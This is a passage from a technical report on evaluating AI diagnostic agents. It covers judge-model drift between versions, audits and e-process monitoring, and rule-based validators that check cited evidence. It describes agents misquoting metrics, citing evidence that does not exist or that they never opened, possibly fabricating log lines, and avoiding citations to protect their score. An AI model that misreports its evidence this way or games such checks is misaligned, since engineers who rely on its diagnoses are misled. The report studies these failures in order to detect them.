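These results contradict a common belief that newer judges are stricter. Qwen clearly became more lenient, with a 95% interval of 0.24 to 0.43 SD on the other proposals. In two later tests on commercial models, GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4, but DeepSeek's larger v4 model was more lenient than its smaller one.

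Gemma's average shift is uncertain, because the interval on the other proposals runs from 0.03 SD more lenient to 0.26 SD stricter. The average is small, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the third of proposals that reviewers had rated lowest and 0.43 SD more lenient on the third they had rated highest. This looks like an improvement, and the new Gemma also matched the reviewers' soundness ratings better than any other judge in the study, with a rank correlation of 0.59, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the rest. A new judge that ranks proposals differently may therefore be a better one, although its scores still can't be compared with the old ones.

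The new Mistral gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It had evidently processed their content, since it wrote a specific justification for each one and, when asked only to list defects, found more in the flawed anchors than in the sound ones. But it failed to turn that assessment into a number. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning raised the standard deviation of the anchor scores from 0.31 to 0.53, still well below the old version's 0.94.

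The 59% figure needs careful interpretation because there are so many ties. Choosing proposals at random would replace 70% of the top 30% on average, and when a program must pick 30% from a pool of near-identical scores, its tie-breaking rule mostly determines the selection. Noise also contributes, since 38% of the old Mistral's own top 30% changed when it scored the proposals a second time. Zhang and Yang's analysis of this noise attributes 12 percentage points of turnover to the version change for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Those figures imply a total turnover of about 52% for Gemma and 34% for Mistral, which doesn't match the table. The version changes clearly reordered proposals, but the exact amounts are uncertain.

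The scores may have shifted because the newer models knew more about the topics. To test this, the researchers gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma the same short list of facts about each proposal. The gap between versions narrowed by only 0.06 SD, with an interval that includes zero. The facts were basic, so expert evidence might have had more effect.

Switching to a judge from another model family usually changed the rankings more than switching within a family. Across twelve cross-family combinations of these judges, 40% to 77% of the entries in the top 30% changed. Ayyagari found a similar difference on Arena-Hard, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ordered about 5 of 45 pairs of models differently, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Sonnet 4.6 disagreed on about 13.

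### Why rescaling repairs only a shifted scale

Rescaling means using a formula to convert one version's scores into the other's. If the new judge scores everything half a point higher, subtracting half a point restores the old scores. The formula can be more complicated, but its only input is the score, so items with the same score always get the same converted score.

A conversion formula turns each score into a single number, so it fails when the new judge orders proposals differently. Suppose the old judge gave two proposals a 6 and the new one gives them a 5 and an 8. No formula can turn 6 into both 5 and 8. A formula also fails when the new judge distinguishes less finely between proposals. The new judge may give a sound and a flawed proposal the same 7, and any formula will convert both sevens to the same number.

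Rescaling with a formula fitted to 40 anchors slightly reduced the average error in predicting the new Qwen's scores, from 0.83 to 0.81 points. For Gemma, it raised the error from 1.01 to 1.20. Even for Qwen, scores changed by very different amounts from one proposal to another. A straight-line formula fitted to the whole pool reduced the spread of these changes by only 7%, although much of that spread was probably noise.

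Rescaling was more useful for the GPT pair, where the new version was stricter by 0.73 SD on 220 proposals. If a team accepted every proposal that scored at least 6, the two versions would disagree on whether to accept 32.7% of the 220 proposals. Rescaling cut this to 19.1%. It didn't change which proposals made the top 30%, because the formula keeps scores in the same order, so it doesn't help a team that selects the highest scores.

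These figures all concern research proposals, so applying them to diagnoses is an inference. When Zhang and Yang tested judges on 48 code-review items, the new Mistral was more lenient than the old one but could still distinguish good code from bad. A judge that fails on proposals may therefore work well on diagnoses, or the reverse. The three kinds of failure could occur with any scored text, but an evaluator has to test whether they occur with diagnoses.

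### An audit before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose a test that takes about 200 judge calls. The evaluator collects anchors of known quality and has both versions score each of them more than once. For root cause analysis, planted faults could supply the anchors, with people labelling how well each explanation supports its diagnosis. The evaluator then asks three questions in order:

1. Can the new judge still tell items apart? If more than half of its scores are the same, or if its average scores for sound and flawed anchors are less than 0.30 SD apart, the team should not use it.
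2. Has the order changed by more than noise would explain? The evaluator compares the rank correlation between the versions with each version's correlation with itself on a second run. If the first is lower than both of the others, the team should rescore everything with the new judge or keep the old one.
3. Has the scale shifted? If more than 10% of the anchors cross the pass mark in either direction, the team should rescale the scores.

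The order of the questions matters because a shift in the average score means little if the scores have collapsed. An evaluator who looked only at Mistral's average would have concluded that it was a more lenient judge and might have subtracted a constant from its scores.

Answering the first question requires both of its criteria. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the anchors, the score gap between sound and flawed ones flagged the new Mistral only 51% of the time. The share of identical scores was far more reliable.

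The second question is the least settled. On the GPT anchors, the correlation between versions was 0.85, and the versions' correlations with themselves were 0.89 and 0.92. Taken literally, the rule would call for rescoring, but Zhang and Yang report rescaling as the right response for this pair. Before the GPT test, they had set thresholds only for the gap between sound and flawed anchors and for the pass mark. Taken literally, the rule would also call for rescoring after the Qwen change, which they treat as mainly a shift in scale. An evaluator would need to decide in advance how large a drop in correlation matters.

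The researchers also chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data. The rule for detecting a collapse raised no false alarms in the later GPT and DeepSeek tests, which supports it, but neither test contained a collapse.

About 24 anchors were enough for judges that worked normally, provided the set included both sound and flawed items. Anchors can still misstate the size of a shift. On the GPT anchors, 12.5% of proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 32.7% in the larger pool. For Gemma, the anchors overstated the average shift. Results close to a threshold therefore need a larger sample.

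### Telling a changed judge from a changed agent

An audit works when the team knows a change is coming. But a provider may update a hosted model without notice, and the team then sees only that the scores have fallen. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) describes a way to tell whether the product or the judge has changed.

The method uses a fixed set of outputs with human labels, called anchors. As the judge scores new outputs, it also re-scores a randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, such as after every fifth output. A program records the gap between the judge's score and the human label. A worse agent can't affect this gap, because the anchors and their labels never change. If the gap changes by more than chance would explain, the judge has changed.

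It is hard to tell whether a change in scores is larger than chance would produce. A team that runs an ordinary significance test after every new score has many chances to get a false alarm. When Li ran such a test at the usual 5% level on a rolling window of scores, it raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated streams in which nothing had changed.

Li instead uses an e-process, a running measure of evidence that works like a gambler's balance in a fair game. Suppose the unchanged judge scores a random anchor below its human label half the time. The program starts with a balance of 1 and, before each anchor, bets 40% of its current balance on the score being below the label. A correct bet multiplies the balance by 1.4, and a wrong one multiplies it by 0.6.

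For an unchanged judge, these factors average out to 1, so the stake doesn't grow on average. Five correct and five wrong bets would reduce it from 1 to about 0.42. But if the judge has become stricter and nine of the next ten scores are below the label, the stake grows to 1.4⁹ × 0.6, or about 12.4. Ville's inequality guarantees that if the judge hasn't changed, the stake has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The team can therefore check after every anchor and raise the alarm as soon as the stake reaches 10.

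Li's version bets on both the size and direction of the gap, and adjusts the bets based on earlier results. For each criterion in the rubric, it runs separate bets on stricter and more lenient scoring. Five criteria give ten chances of a false alarm, so a stake must reach 100 instead of 10 to raise an alarm.

A second e-process monitors the scores of new outputs for a drop in quality. A stricter judge would also lower these scores, so this process may raise an alarm before the anchor alarm. The program therefore waits for a set number of outputs, called the guard window, before it attributes the drop to the product. With a window of 300 outputs and a product alarm at output 800, the program concludes that the judge has changed if an anchor alarm comes by output 1,100. Otherwise, it concludes that the product has changed.

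Li tested the method on human-rated chatbot answers and on summaries, using simulated streams of 1,200 outputs in which the change came at output 300. The main results for the chatbot answers were as follows:

| What changed | Anchors | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced by 3.5 Flash, which was slightly more lenient | 200, one re-scored every 5 outputs | Detected in 60 of 60 runs |
| Same replacement | 50, one re-scored every 20 outputs | Detected in 4 of 60 runs |
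| Stricter judge prompt, with or without a worse product | 200, one re-scored every 5 outputs | Judge blamed in 110 of 120 runs, product in 10 |

The median detection delay in the first row was 498 outputs, which would be a long wait for a team that diagnoses a few incidents a day. Such a team could re-score the anchors daily instead. The first row is also an easier test of telling the two causes apart than the stricter prompt, because a more lenient judge raises scores and the product alarm responds only to falling scores.

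Using too few anchors can be worse than using none. In another test, Li made the judge artificially harsher and used 50 anchors, re-scoring one every 20 outputs, with a guard window of only 50. The product alarm usually went off first, and the program wrongly attributed the change to the product in 48 of 60 runs in which only the judge had changed.

The method can also miss a real decline in the product. When the judge and the product both change, the intended verdict is "judge", so the team may not notice the decline until it has dealt with the judge. The e-process tracks average gaps, so it could also miss a change like Gemma's, because stricter scores on weak items and more lenient scores on strong ones could leave the average almost the same. The rank comparison in Zhang and Yang's audit would be more likely to detect such a change.

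Fixed anchors also can't show that a judge has become less accurate on newer agents, because the judge would score the old anchors as before even while misjudging explanations unlike any in the set. Li notes that the labels also stop being a good reference if people's standards change. Evaluators therefore need to periodically add newly labelled examples and start a new baseline each time. They can use the same labels to estimate the judge's error rates and correct its pass rates.

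### What pinning a version achieves

Pinning a judge means specifying its exact version instead of a general product name. This prevents the most obvious kind of drift, an upgrade that nobody on the team chose. The team also has to keep the prompt fixed.

Pinning the judge to a dated version does not remove noise, as the repeated runs at temperature 0 show. With a hosted model, pinning also depends on the provider, which Zhang and Yang point out can change how it serves a dated version without changing the name. Ayyagari could confirm only that the service reported the same version throughout the main experiment. Re-scoring anchors is therefore worthwhile even with a pinned judge.

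Providers also retire models. Ayyagari had planned to compare two versions of Gemini Pro, but the platform withdrew the older one during the study. A downloaded copy of an open-weight judge avoids this problem, although it will still have to score explanations from newer agents.

A complete audit record makes a forced change of judge easier to handle, because the team can rescore past diagnoses with the new judge and compare all agents on one scale. The best time to do this is while the old judge is still available, so that both can score the anchors and a sample of recent diagnoses.

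## Checking evidence references by rule

A program can check some of the evidence in an explanation without a judge model, which avoids judge drift. If the agent states exactly where each piece of evidence is, the program can check whether a cited log line exists and whether a quoted number matches the stored one. Much of the explanation still has to be read for its meaning.

### What the agent submits

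Alongside its prose, the agent submits a file of claims. A claim is a single statement that evidence could confirm or contradict. Each claim comes with one or more evidence references, which are machine-readable pointers to a log line, metric value, trace or file. In an invented incident, one claim might look like this:

```
claim: The checkout service started release 2.3 at 14:02.
reference:
  id:        log-208
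  component: checkout
  time:      14:02 UTC
  quote:     "Release 2.3 started"
```

By contrast, the evidence field in ITBench's file holds a written summary, which a program can't look up.

The prose may still contain statements that are not in any of the claims. An evaluator can prevent this by requiring every factual sentence to cite the claim it is based on, or by showing engineers only the claims.

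Sometimes the evidence is that something didn't happen. If a diagnosis depends on nobody having changed the configuration that day, there is no record to cite. The agent can instead cite a search of the change log, and the program can repeat the search on the stored data to confirm that it returns nothing.

### The validator, step by step

The validator is a short program with three main inputs: the agent's file, a frozen copy of the evidence, and the tool log, which records what every tool call returned to the agent. It runs these checks on each reference and stops at the first failure:

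```
check(ref):
    if ref lacks a required field:            return BAD_FORMAT
    record = frozen_evidence.find(ref.id)
    if record does not exist:                 return NOT_FOUND
    if ref.quote does not match record:       return MISQUOTED
    if record.time is outside the window:     return WRONG_TIME
    if record.component != ref.component:     return WRONG_COMPONENT
    if no tool call returned record:          return NOT_OPENED
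    return VALID

validity score = VALID references / all references
```

The first three checks have to run in this order, because the program can't look up an identifier it can't read or compare a quote with a missing record. Stopping at the first failure gives each reference a single reason code, which makes the results easy to count, but a developer fixing an agent may prefer to see every failure.

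The evaluator should set the time window before seeing any diagnoses. The window has to open well before the first alert, since someone may have made the harmful change hours earlier. An agent may cite yesterday's memory use to show what is normal. The validator would reject that reference as WRONG_TIME unless the format has a separate label for baseline evidence, with its own window.

The component check also needs a list of aliases, like the one in ITBench.

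The software that runs the tools should write the tool log, so that the agent can't edit it. "Opened" should mean that the quoted text reached the model. If a search matches 500 log lines but returns only the first 50, the agent hasn't seen the other 450. If the agent can run commands on the system, it can create log lines and cite them, so the frozen copy should leave out records that come from the agent's actions.

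### A worked example

In the invented incident, the agent concludes that release 2.3 introduced a memory leak in the checkout service and submits four references.

| What the agent cites | What the validator finds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| log-208, 14:02: "Release 2.3 started" | The frozen copy has the same text, and the agent opened it | VALID |
| metric-031, 14:10: memory use of 97% | The stored value is 79% | MISQUOTED |
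| trace-977, 14:11: a checkout request that timed out | No trace has this identifier | NOT_FOUND |
| log-215, 14:12: "Out of memory, process killed" | The frozen copy has the same text, but no tool call returned it | NOT_OPENED |

The validity score is 1 of 4, or 25%. Anyone with the agent's file, the frozen evidence, the tool log and the validator's code and settings can recompute it.

The agent may still have named the right cause. It may have misquoted the metric by swapping two digits, although 97% makes a memory leak look far more urgent than 79% does. It could have guessed the line in the fourth reference, which it had never seen, because standard error messages are predictable and log identifiers often run in sequence.

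The share alone can mislead. If the agent added four trivial but valid references, its score would rise to 5 of 8, or 63%, with the same three failures. Evaluators should therefore also report the counts and reason codes. They also need a rule for diagnoses with no references, where the share is undefined. If they leave such cases out of the average, an agent can protect its score by citing nothing.

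### Getting the same result every time

The validator is deterministic only if its data, code and tolerances stay fixed.

Monitoring systems often delete old logs and merge old metrics into hourly averages, so a reference that was valid in March may fail in June if the validator queries the live system. The evaluator should copy the evidence when the agent runs and record a hash of the copy. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the hash. *DiagChain* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) publishes a list of such hashes for a benchmark in which agents reconstruct cyberattacks from security logs.

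Their benchmark also shows why a reference has to specify which version of the data it belongs to. It has three versions of each attack, with different amounts of background activity, and the records are numbered separately in each. One malicious web request is record E0001 in the cleanest version, E0007 in the noisier one and E0130 in the largest. In the noisier version, E0001 is an ordinary page request, so a validator that loaded that version instead of the cleanest would find a real record with the right number but the wrong contents.

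The evaluator also has to record the versions of the validator and of the software it depends on. To score an attack, the DiagChain evaluator pairs the agent's steps with the reference steps so that the pairs share as many records as possible. It uses a standard optimal algorithm if one is available, and otherwise an exact or a greedy method. Suppose step A shares three records with reference step 1 and two with step 2, while step B shares two with step 1 and none with step 2. A greedy method takes the largest overlap first, so it pairs A with 1 and leaves B unmatched, for a total of three shared records. The optimal method pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of four. Each method always gives the same result on the same input, but two computers with different software could use different methods and produce different scores. Liu and colleagues list their software versions, which lets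 others avoid this problem.

Checks on numbers need a stated tolerance, so that "79%" passes when the stored value is 0.7934. One workable rule is to round the stored value to as many digits as the agent gave and then require an exact match. A percentage tolerance is riskier. The test set by Sivalingam and colleagues includes a deliberate error that reports a 452% rise as 470%, and a tolerance of 5% would accept it. The reference also has to state how the system summarised the metric, because memory use can average 79% over a minute and still peak at 97%.

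To compare times, the validator should convert them all to one time zone, allow for small differences between machines' clocks, and apply a fixed rule for whether a record exactly on the edge of the window counts. For text, it might ignore extra spaces but require every word to match.

These conditions make the scoring repeatable, but the agent may cite different records on its next run. Liu and colleagues ran each model once per case in their main experiment, so a second run could produce different scores even with the same evaluator.

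### Which steps use a model

Several research systems use parts of this design, but most also rely on a model at some point. *Evidence-Grounded Ensemble Diagnosis of 802.11 Packet Captures* (Henry, Pradhan and Popovic, 2026) presents PROBE, which diagnoses failed Wi-Fi connections from recordings of network traffic. *Active Evidence-Seeking and Diagnostic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhan, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses a measure called StrictEQ to score the evidence that models cite when they act as doctors. JustDiag, which Bi and colleagues tested on data-centre incidents, keeps a record that links its conclusions to telemetry.

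| System or measure | Steps done by fixed rules | Steps that depend on a model |
|---|---|---|
| PROBE | Checking that cited messages exist, and comparing them with a reference set | Marking which evidence contributes, and helping to choose the reference set |
| DiagChain | Removing unknown or unseen references, and computing all five main scores | Drafting some reference steps, which a researcher then checked |
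| StrictEQ | Counting the cases with the top score | Scoring the evidence in each case |
| JustDiag | Removing references to missing items, and adding up verdicts on claims | Giving the verdicts, and scoring the final diagnosis |

### Existence checks in network recordings

PROBE first converts a recording into text and numbers every frame, which is a single transmitted message. The same recording always produces the same text. The model has to cite frame numbers, and a program calculates how valid its evidence is:

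E = (cited frames that exist ÷ all cited frames) × (evidence items marked as contributing ÷ all evidence items)

The first factor checks whether the cited evidence exists, so it falls if a model cites frame 200 in a recording of 53 frames. The second factor depends on which of its evidence items the model itself marks as contributing to its conclusion. A model that marks everything gets the full score, while one that cites only real frames but marks two of its five items gets 0.4. Henry and colleagues say their reliability score, which includes E, doesn't depend on the model's assessment of itself, but the second factor does.

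The reliability score combines E with two measures of agreement, one between repeated runs and one between two models. The paper's rule lets a diagnosis skip human review if it scores at least 0.70. The 103 scored cases ranged from 0.075 to 0.625, so none would have qualified. The 96% "auto-accept rate" in the paper is the share of final outputs that the researchers counted as correct. They attribute the low values of E to models that didn't consistently mark their evidence as contributing. An evaluator could avoid this problem by reporting the existence check separately.

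The reliability score also didn't predict errors. When PROBE chose a diagnosis by majority vote, a correct output had a higher reliability score than an incorrect one only about 55% of the time (chance is 50%).

To evaluate the finished system, Henry and colleagues compared the frames it cited with a reference set for each recording. Their framework also matches each frame's protocol type exactly, for example whether it is a disconnection message. Key frames, which show the failure directly, count five times as much as other relevant frames. Suppose the reference has two key frames and two others, and a model cites one key frame, both others and one irrelevant frame. The correct frames have a total weight of 5 + 1 + 1 = 7, the missed key frame has a weight of 5 and the irrelevant frame has a weight of 1. The weighted F1 is 2 × 7 / (2 × 7 + 5 + 1) = 0.70, compared with an ordinary F1 of 0.75.

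The study covered 87 recordings, some of which two experts had reviewed, for a total of 104 cases:

| Source of the cited frames | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|
| Human experts | 0.871 |
| One call to Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.912 |
| Majority vote over three Sonnet runs | 0.842 |
| Full PROBE system | 0.957 |

In the full system, Claude Opus 4.1 compares the candidate diagnoses with the recording instead of taking a vote. This probably helps, but the table overstates the system's lead over the human experts, because the system received the experts' notes as input and the same two Claude models had helped write the reference answers.

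The full system's score of 0.957 also leaves out four cases in which Opus returned malformed output. Counting those cases as zero would lower the score to about 0.920, barely above that of a single Sonnet call. A validator should therefore count malformed output as a failure.

A diagnosis can also get a good frame score but name the wrong cause. Checking the cause would need a judge model, and Henry and colleagues left that for future work.

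### References removed before scoring

DiagChain applies its rules while the agent is working. The agent searches the security logs and builds a list of the attacker's steps, citing records for each one. If it tries to submit a step without citing any record it has retrieved, a program blocks the step and starts another search, provided the agent has turns left. At the end, the program deletes any reference to a record the agent never retrieved, then deletes any step with no references left. The program never adds or reorders steps.

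The filter protects the reader from invented evidence but hides how often the agent invented it. If an agent submitted the four references in the worked example, the filter would delete the nonexistent trace and the unopened log line. A validator run afterwards would find one valid reference out of two. Evaluators should therefore compute the validity score on the agent's original file and make repairs later. JustDiag has the same limitation because it immediately removes links to items that don't exist.

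DiagChain's check that cited records were retrieved is also looser than checking quotations against the text the agent saw. The agent receives at most 900 characters of each record, so it could cite a record without having seen the decisive part. It cites only record numbers, so the program has no quotation to compare.

The tool log is useful for more than rejecting references. By combining it with the reference answers, Liu and colleagues could find where an agent first went wrong on each step of an attack. The benchmark has 849 reference steps in 69 cases:

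| First failure on a step | GPT-5.5 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|
| Never retrieved any evidence for it | 14.8% | 19.7% |
| Retrieved evidence but cited none | 5.8% | 43.6% |
| Cited only part of the retrieved evidence | 9.2% | 7.2% |
| Cited all of it but put the step out of order | 30.6% | 18.0% |
| None | 39.6% | 11.5% |

GPT-5.5 did best of the six configurations tested. Llama 4 Scout mostly failed to use evidence it had already found, so better search tools alone wouldn't help it much. The percentages mainly reflect long attacks, because 15 of the 69 cases contain 576 of the steps. The ordering row is strict, since one misplaced step can make several others count as out of order.

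A test on 12 cases suggests that the workflow around a model affects how much relevant evidence it omits. The GLM-5.2 model left out 30.6% of the relevant evidence it had found when it used search alone, compared with 5.4% when it used the full workflow, which included the reference checks. The workflow added several features at once, so the test can't isolate the effect of the checks.

Even a fully deterministic score can mislead when there is little evidence to score. When each search returned only one record, GLM-5.2 left out none of the relevant evidence it found, but it had found evidence for only 24.9% of the steps.

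### Fixed calculations on a model's opinions

Zhan and colleagues call their evaluation protocol deterministic, but it relies on a model for its main decisions. They tested 15 models in the role of doctor on 468 simulated cases. In the interactive test, the model being tested starts with the patient's basic details and main complaint, has up to ten turns to request information, and then gives a diagnosis with three pieces of evidence. StrictEQ is the share of cases in which the evidence gets the top score of 2.

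In the paper's protocol, the evaluator first matches each piece of evidence to the record of the conversation, so that facts the model never obtained count as invented. The match is by meaning, and the paper gives no fixed rule for it. DeepSeek-v3 then scores the evidence from 0 to 2 for how well it supports the diagnosis, so only the final count follows a fixed rule. The claim that the protocol is deterministic rests on running DeepSeek-v3 at temperature 0, but some verdicts from other judges still changed between runs at that setting.

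The printed scoring prompt tells DeepSeek-v3 to compare the evidence with the clinical case but doesn't mention the conversation, so a test result in the case file could earn full credit even if the model never requested it. A fixed rule could prevent this. The simulated patient is instructed to repeat the case file word for word, so if models had to quote its replies exactly, a text search of the conversation could confirm each quotation.

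On average, the models' diagnostic accuracy was 12.75 percentage points lower in the interactive test than when they received the whole case file, and their StrictEQ was 24.36 points lower. The models probably did struggle to collect evidence, but the size of the StrictEQ drop depends on the judgment of DeepSeek-v3, which was also one of the 15 models tested. The paper gives DeepSeek-v3's own StrictEQ as 50.2% in a table, which would rank it third, and as 54.3% in the text, which would rank it first. With exact references and a published validator, readers could recompute the score to see which figure is correct.

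JustDiag keeps a more detailed record. Each piece of evidence has an identifier, a source, a location in that source and a description. Findings cite the evidence, and each possible cause has a set of claims to test. Models acting as specialists then label the evidence for each claim as supporting, contradicting or insufficient, and assign a confidence score. A program multiplies that score by 1.5, 1 or 0.75, depending on the claim's priority, and ranks the possible causes by total support minus total contradiction.

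Anyone with the record can recompute these totals, but that doesn't make them accurate, because the numbers being added come from a model's judgment. In the incident that JustDiag attributed to disk writes and the engineers attributed to inbound traffic, three claims contributed 6.90, 7.43 and 4.40 to the disk explanation, for a total of 18.73, compared with 0.98 for the runner-up. A validator could use the stored source and location to check the descriptions against the telemetry, but Bi and colleagues don't describe this step.

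Across the 66 incidents, JustDiag scored higher than a version of the same system without these mechanisms. The outcome score rose from 51.0 to 57.7 and the process score from 44.0 to 50.5, but the average run took 457 seconds instead of 316. GPT-5.4 gave both scores, so the usual doubts about LLM judges apply to these gains. Outcome scores also again varied widely between incidents.

### What a passing reference proves

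If a reference passes every check, the record exists in the frozen copy, the agent quoted it correctly, it comes from the stated component and the allowed period, and a tool returned it to the agent. The checks don't show that the record supports the claim, or that the agent chose its diagnosis because of that record. The record itself may also be wrong, for example if a sensor is faulty.

An explanation can cite valid references and still reach a false conclusion, as happened with one of the Wi-Fi recordings. A device tried to look up a web address over an encrypted connection and got no reply. It then made an ordinary lookup, which succeeded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited real frames and described real events, but concluded that the lookup had failed.

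A model can cite exactly the right evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. All 104 Wi-Fi cases contained a confirmed failure, and a single call to Sonnet missed 22 of them. In six of those 22, Sonnet cited the same frames as the reference answer, for a weighted F1 of 1, but concluded that nothing was wrong.

In one DiagChain case, GPT-5.5 retrieved all nine relevant records and cited each once. But it placed a password-spraying attack, in which someone tries common passwords on many accounts, third in the sequence instead of fifth, before two suspicious sign-ins that had happened earlier. Every reference was valid, so the program accepted the submission.

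## Comparing the evidence with the fault's known path

A validator can confirm that a cited log line is real, but the line may have nothing to do with the fault. When researchers plant the fault themselves, they know where it started and can work out how it spread. A program can then test whether the agent looked at the components the fault passed through.

### From a planted fault to a known path

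With fault injection, the cause is known from the start, but finding the propagation path takes more work. In a data pipeline, a program can read most of the path from the code. A pipeline is a series of database tables, each computed from earlier ones, and the query that computes a table names the tables it reads. Kwok's benchmark, DataTrace, turns these dependencies into a graph. A program then plants one fault, such as a renamed column or a wrong date filter, re-runs the pipeline and records what goes wrong downstream. The graph gives the reference path from the fault to the symptom, so nobody has to annotate each case by hand.

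The reference path can be no more accurate than the graph. To check the graph, Kwok changed one source column at a time in 13 projects, re-ran the queries and recorded which output columns changed. The graph contained 904 of the 958 links through which values passed from column to column, and none of its links were false.

A fault in a network of services may spread along only some of the links, so a map of which program calls which isn't enough to establish its path. In *Beyond Fault Localization*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reconstructed the paths of 500 planted faults in a train-booking system from the place and time of each fault, the telemetry from before and after it, and the map of calls. Two reviewers then accepted or rejected each path. They agreed on 97.4% of the paths, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.59 because each reviewer accepted almost 97% of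 them.

A planted fault may also have no effect. In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in systems that run on Kubernetes, software that distributes programs across many machines. If researchers bar new programs from one machine, Kubernetes may start them on another. Wang and colleagues rejected 46 of 800 planned faults because the faults produced no stable symptom that an agent could diagnose. Lu and colleagues took their incidents from RCABench, a benchmark introduced in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark*. RCABench includes only faults that measurably lower the success rate or speed of users' requests.

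### Evidence recall, precision and F1

DataTrace records every table, log or other item that the agent inspects. If V is the set of inspected items and P is the set of items on the reference path, then

evidence recall = |V ∩ P| / |P|

evidence precision = |V ∩ P| / |V|

evidence F1 = 2 × recall × precision / (recall + precision)

where |V ∩ P| is the number of items in both sets. Suppose the path has three items and the agent inspects five, including all three on the path. Its recall is 1, its precision is 0.6 and its F1 is 0.75.

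Kwok counts a diagnosis as grounded if it names the correct cause and its evidence recall is at least 0.5. A correct diagnosis with lower recall is an unsupported correct answer, or "lucky guess". The conditional unsupported rate is the share of correct answers that are unsupported:

conditional unsupported rate = unsupported correct answers / all correct answers

For example, if an agent is right in 50 of 100 runs, but inspected less than half of the path in 10 of those 50, its accuracy is 50%, its grounded accuracy is 40% and its conditional unsupported rate is 20%. Precision does not affect this last rate, so an agent that opens everything can still pass.

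### The stale exchange rate

In Kwok's main example, a dashboard shows daily revenue of $124 million when it should show $127 million. No test fails and the pipeline reports no error. The cause is a date filter that is off by one, so the exchange-rate table supplies the previous day's rates. The error spreads as follows:

exchange rates → payments → revenue → dashboard figure

The reference path contains the exchange rates, the payments and the dependencies between the tables. Two agents name the exchange-rate table as the cause. One inspects the rates and the payments and traces the dependencies, so its recall is 1. The other reads only the dashboard figure and the build log, a record of the pipeline's last run, and then guesses.

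Kwok gives the guesser a recall of 1/3, but the formula gives 0/3 because neither the dashboard figure nor the build log is on the reference path. Adding the dashboard figure to the path would give 1/4, which doesn't match Kwok's figure either.

The published value would make sense if the program counted naming the exchange-rate table in the answer as inspecting it. A larger collection of 20,026 DataTrace runs is consistent with this. About 59% of those runs were correct, and fewer than one in a thousand of the correct ones had a recall below 0.1. But this could also be because the agents opened at least one item on the path in nearly every run.

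The guesser fails the 0.5 threshold either way. But on a path with only two items, credit for naming the cause would give a pure guess a recall of 0.5, enough to count as grounded. Paths in DataTrace have two to seven items, so anyone who reuses the code should check how it treats the submitted answer.

### How often correct answers lack support

Kwok tested seven models on 64 tasks, with two attempts at each, for 896 runs. On average, the models found the correct cause 48% of the time, and 18% of a model's correct answers were unsupported.

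| Model | Correct | Correct and grounded | Unsupported share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.8% | 58.6% | 14.8% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.1% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 63.3% | 52.3% | 17.3% |
| GLM-5.2 | 49.2% | 39.8% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 41.4% | 34.4% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 30.5% | 23.4% | 23.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.5% | 16.4% | 16.0% |

Better models found more causes, but the unsupported share didn't clearly fall. The estimates are rough, with a 95% interval of 0% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Requiring evidence also left the order of the seven models unchanged, so the check added little here for choosing a model. It is more useful for deciding whether to trust a particular diagnosis.

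The 18% figure also depends on the threshold. In the larger collection of runs, which had a different mix of models and tasks, the unsupported share was 0.5% with a threshold of 0.2, 41.1% with 0.5 and 69.7% with 0.6. The order of the fault types was more stable, with an average rank correlation of 0.84 between thresholds. Comparisons of how often agents skip the evidence for different kinds of fault are therefore safer than any single percentage.

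### Clues in the error message

All 75 unsupported correct answers in the main test came from tasks with an explicit failure, such as an error message or a failed test. In the tasks where a value was silently wrong, the models found the cause in 105 of 294 runs, and each time they had inspected at least half of the path. The exchange-rate case is a silent error, so the kind of guess it illustrates never occurred in the main test.

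An explicit error can reveal a fault's cause. For example, when someone renames a column, a later query fails with an error that names the missing column, so an agent can state the cause without opening the table where the change happened. In a pilot study, GPT-5 found the cause in every renamed-column case, but 92% of its answers were unsupported.

Kwok tested this explanation by hiding the logs from GPT-5 mini and replacing the precise symptom with a general description. Unsupported correct answers fell from 15% of runs to none, and accuracy fell from 35% to 10%, although each condition had only 20 runs. In a separate test, hiding the logs but keeping the precise symptom barely changed GPT-5's accuracy (43% to 42%), so the useful clue was probably in the symptom description.

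"Lucky guess" is a harsh name for some of these answers, because an error message that names a column is evidence an engineer might reasonably act on. Low recall shows that the agent didn't trace the fault along the reference path, but the agent may still have had a reason for its answer.

### Opening evidence and using it

An agent can also open the right items without relying on them. Kwok tested this with DeepSeek V4 Flash on 55 tasks. The first time a tool call returned each item on the reference path, a program replaced the item's contents with a notice that access was restricted. Of the 17 diagnoses that were grounded in the normal runs, only two changed. The sample is small, and the agent may have found the same facts elsewhere, but the result gives little reason to treat high recall as proof that the agent based its answer on the evidence.

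High recall doesn't guarantee a correct answer either. In another test, Kwok built ten cases from real user complaints about database queries. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini opened every item on the path in every run, but GPT-5 named the wrong cause in 30% of its runs and GPT-5 mini in 55%.

DataTrace separately measures reasoning recall, which is based on whether the agent carried out and justified each step of the reference reasoning. A judge model decides whether a step was justified. When two judge models graded the same runs, their average scores were almost identical (0.679 and 0.687), but they agreed much less on individual runs (kappa 0.33). Kwok therefore draws conclusions only from the averages. Evidence recall avoids this disagreement because anyone with the saved runs can recompute it.

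### Training with evidence recall as a reward

Evidence recall can also serve as a training reward, and persuasive writing can't raise it. Kwok used it to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model with reinforcement learning. In each round, the model attempted every selected task 12 times. It earned a reward for a correct answer, plus a bonus that grew with evidence recall, and lost some reward if it blamed a decoy the researchers had planted.

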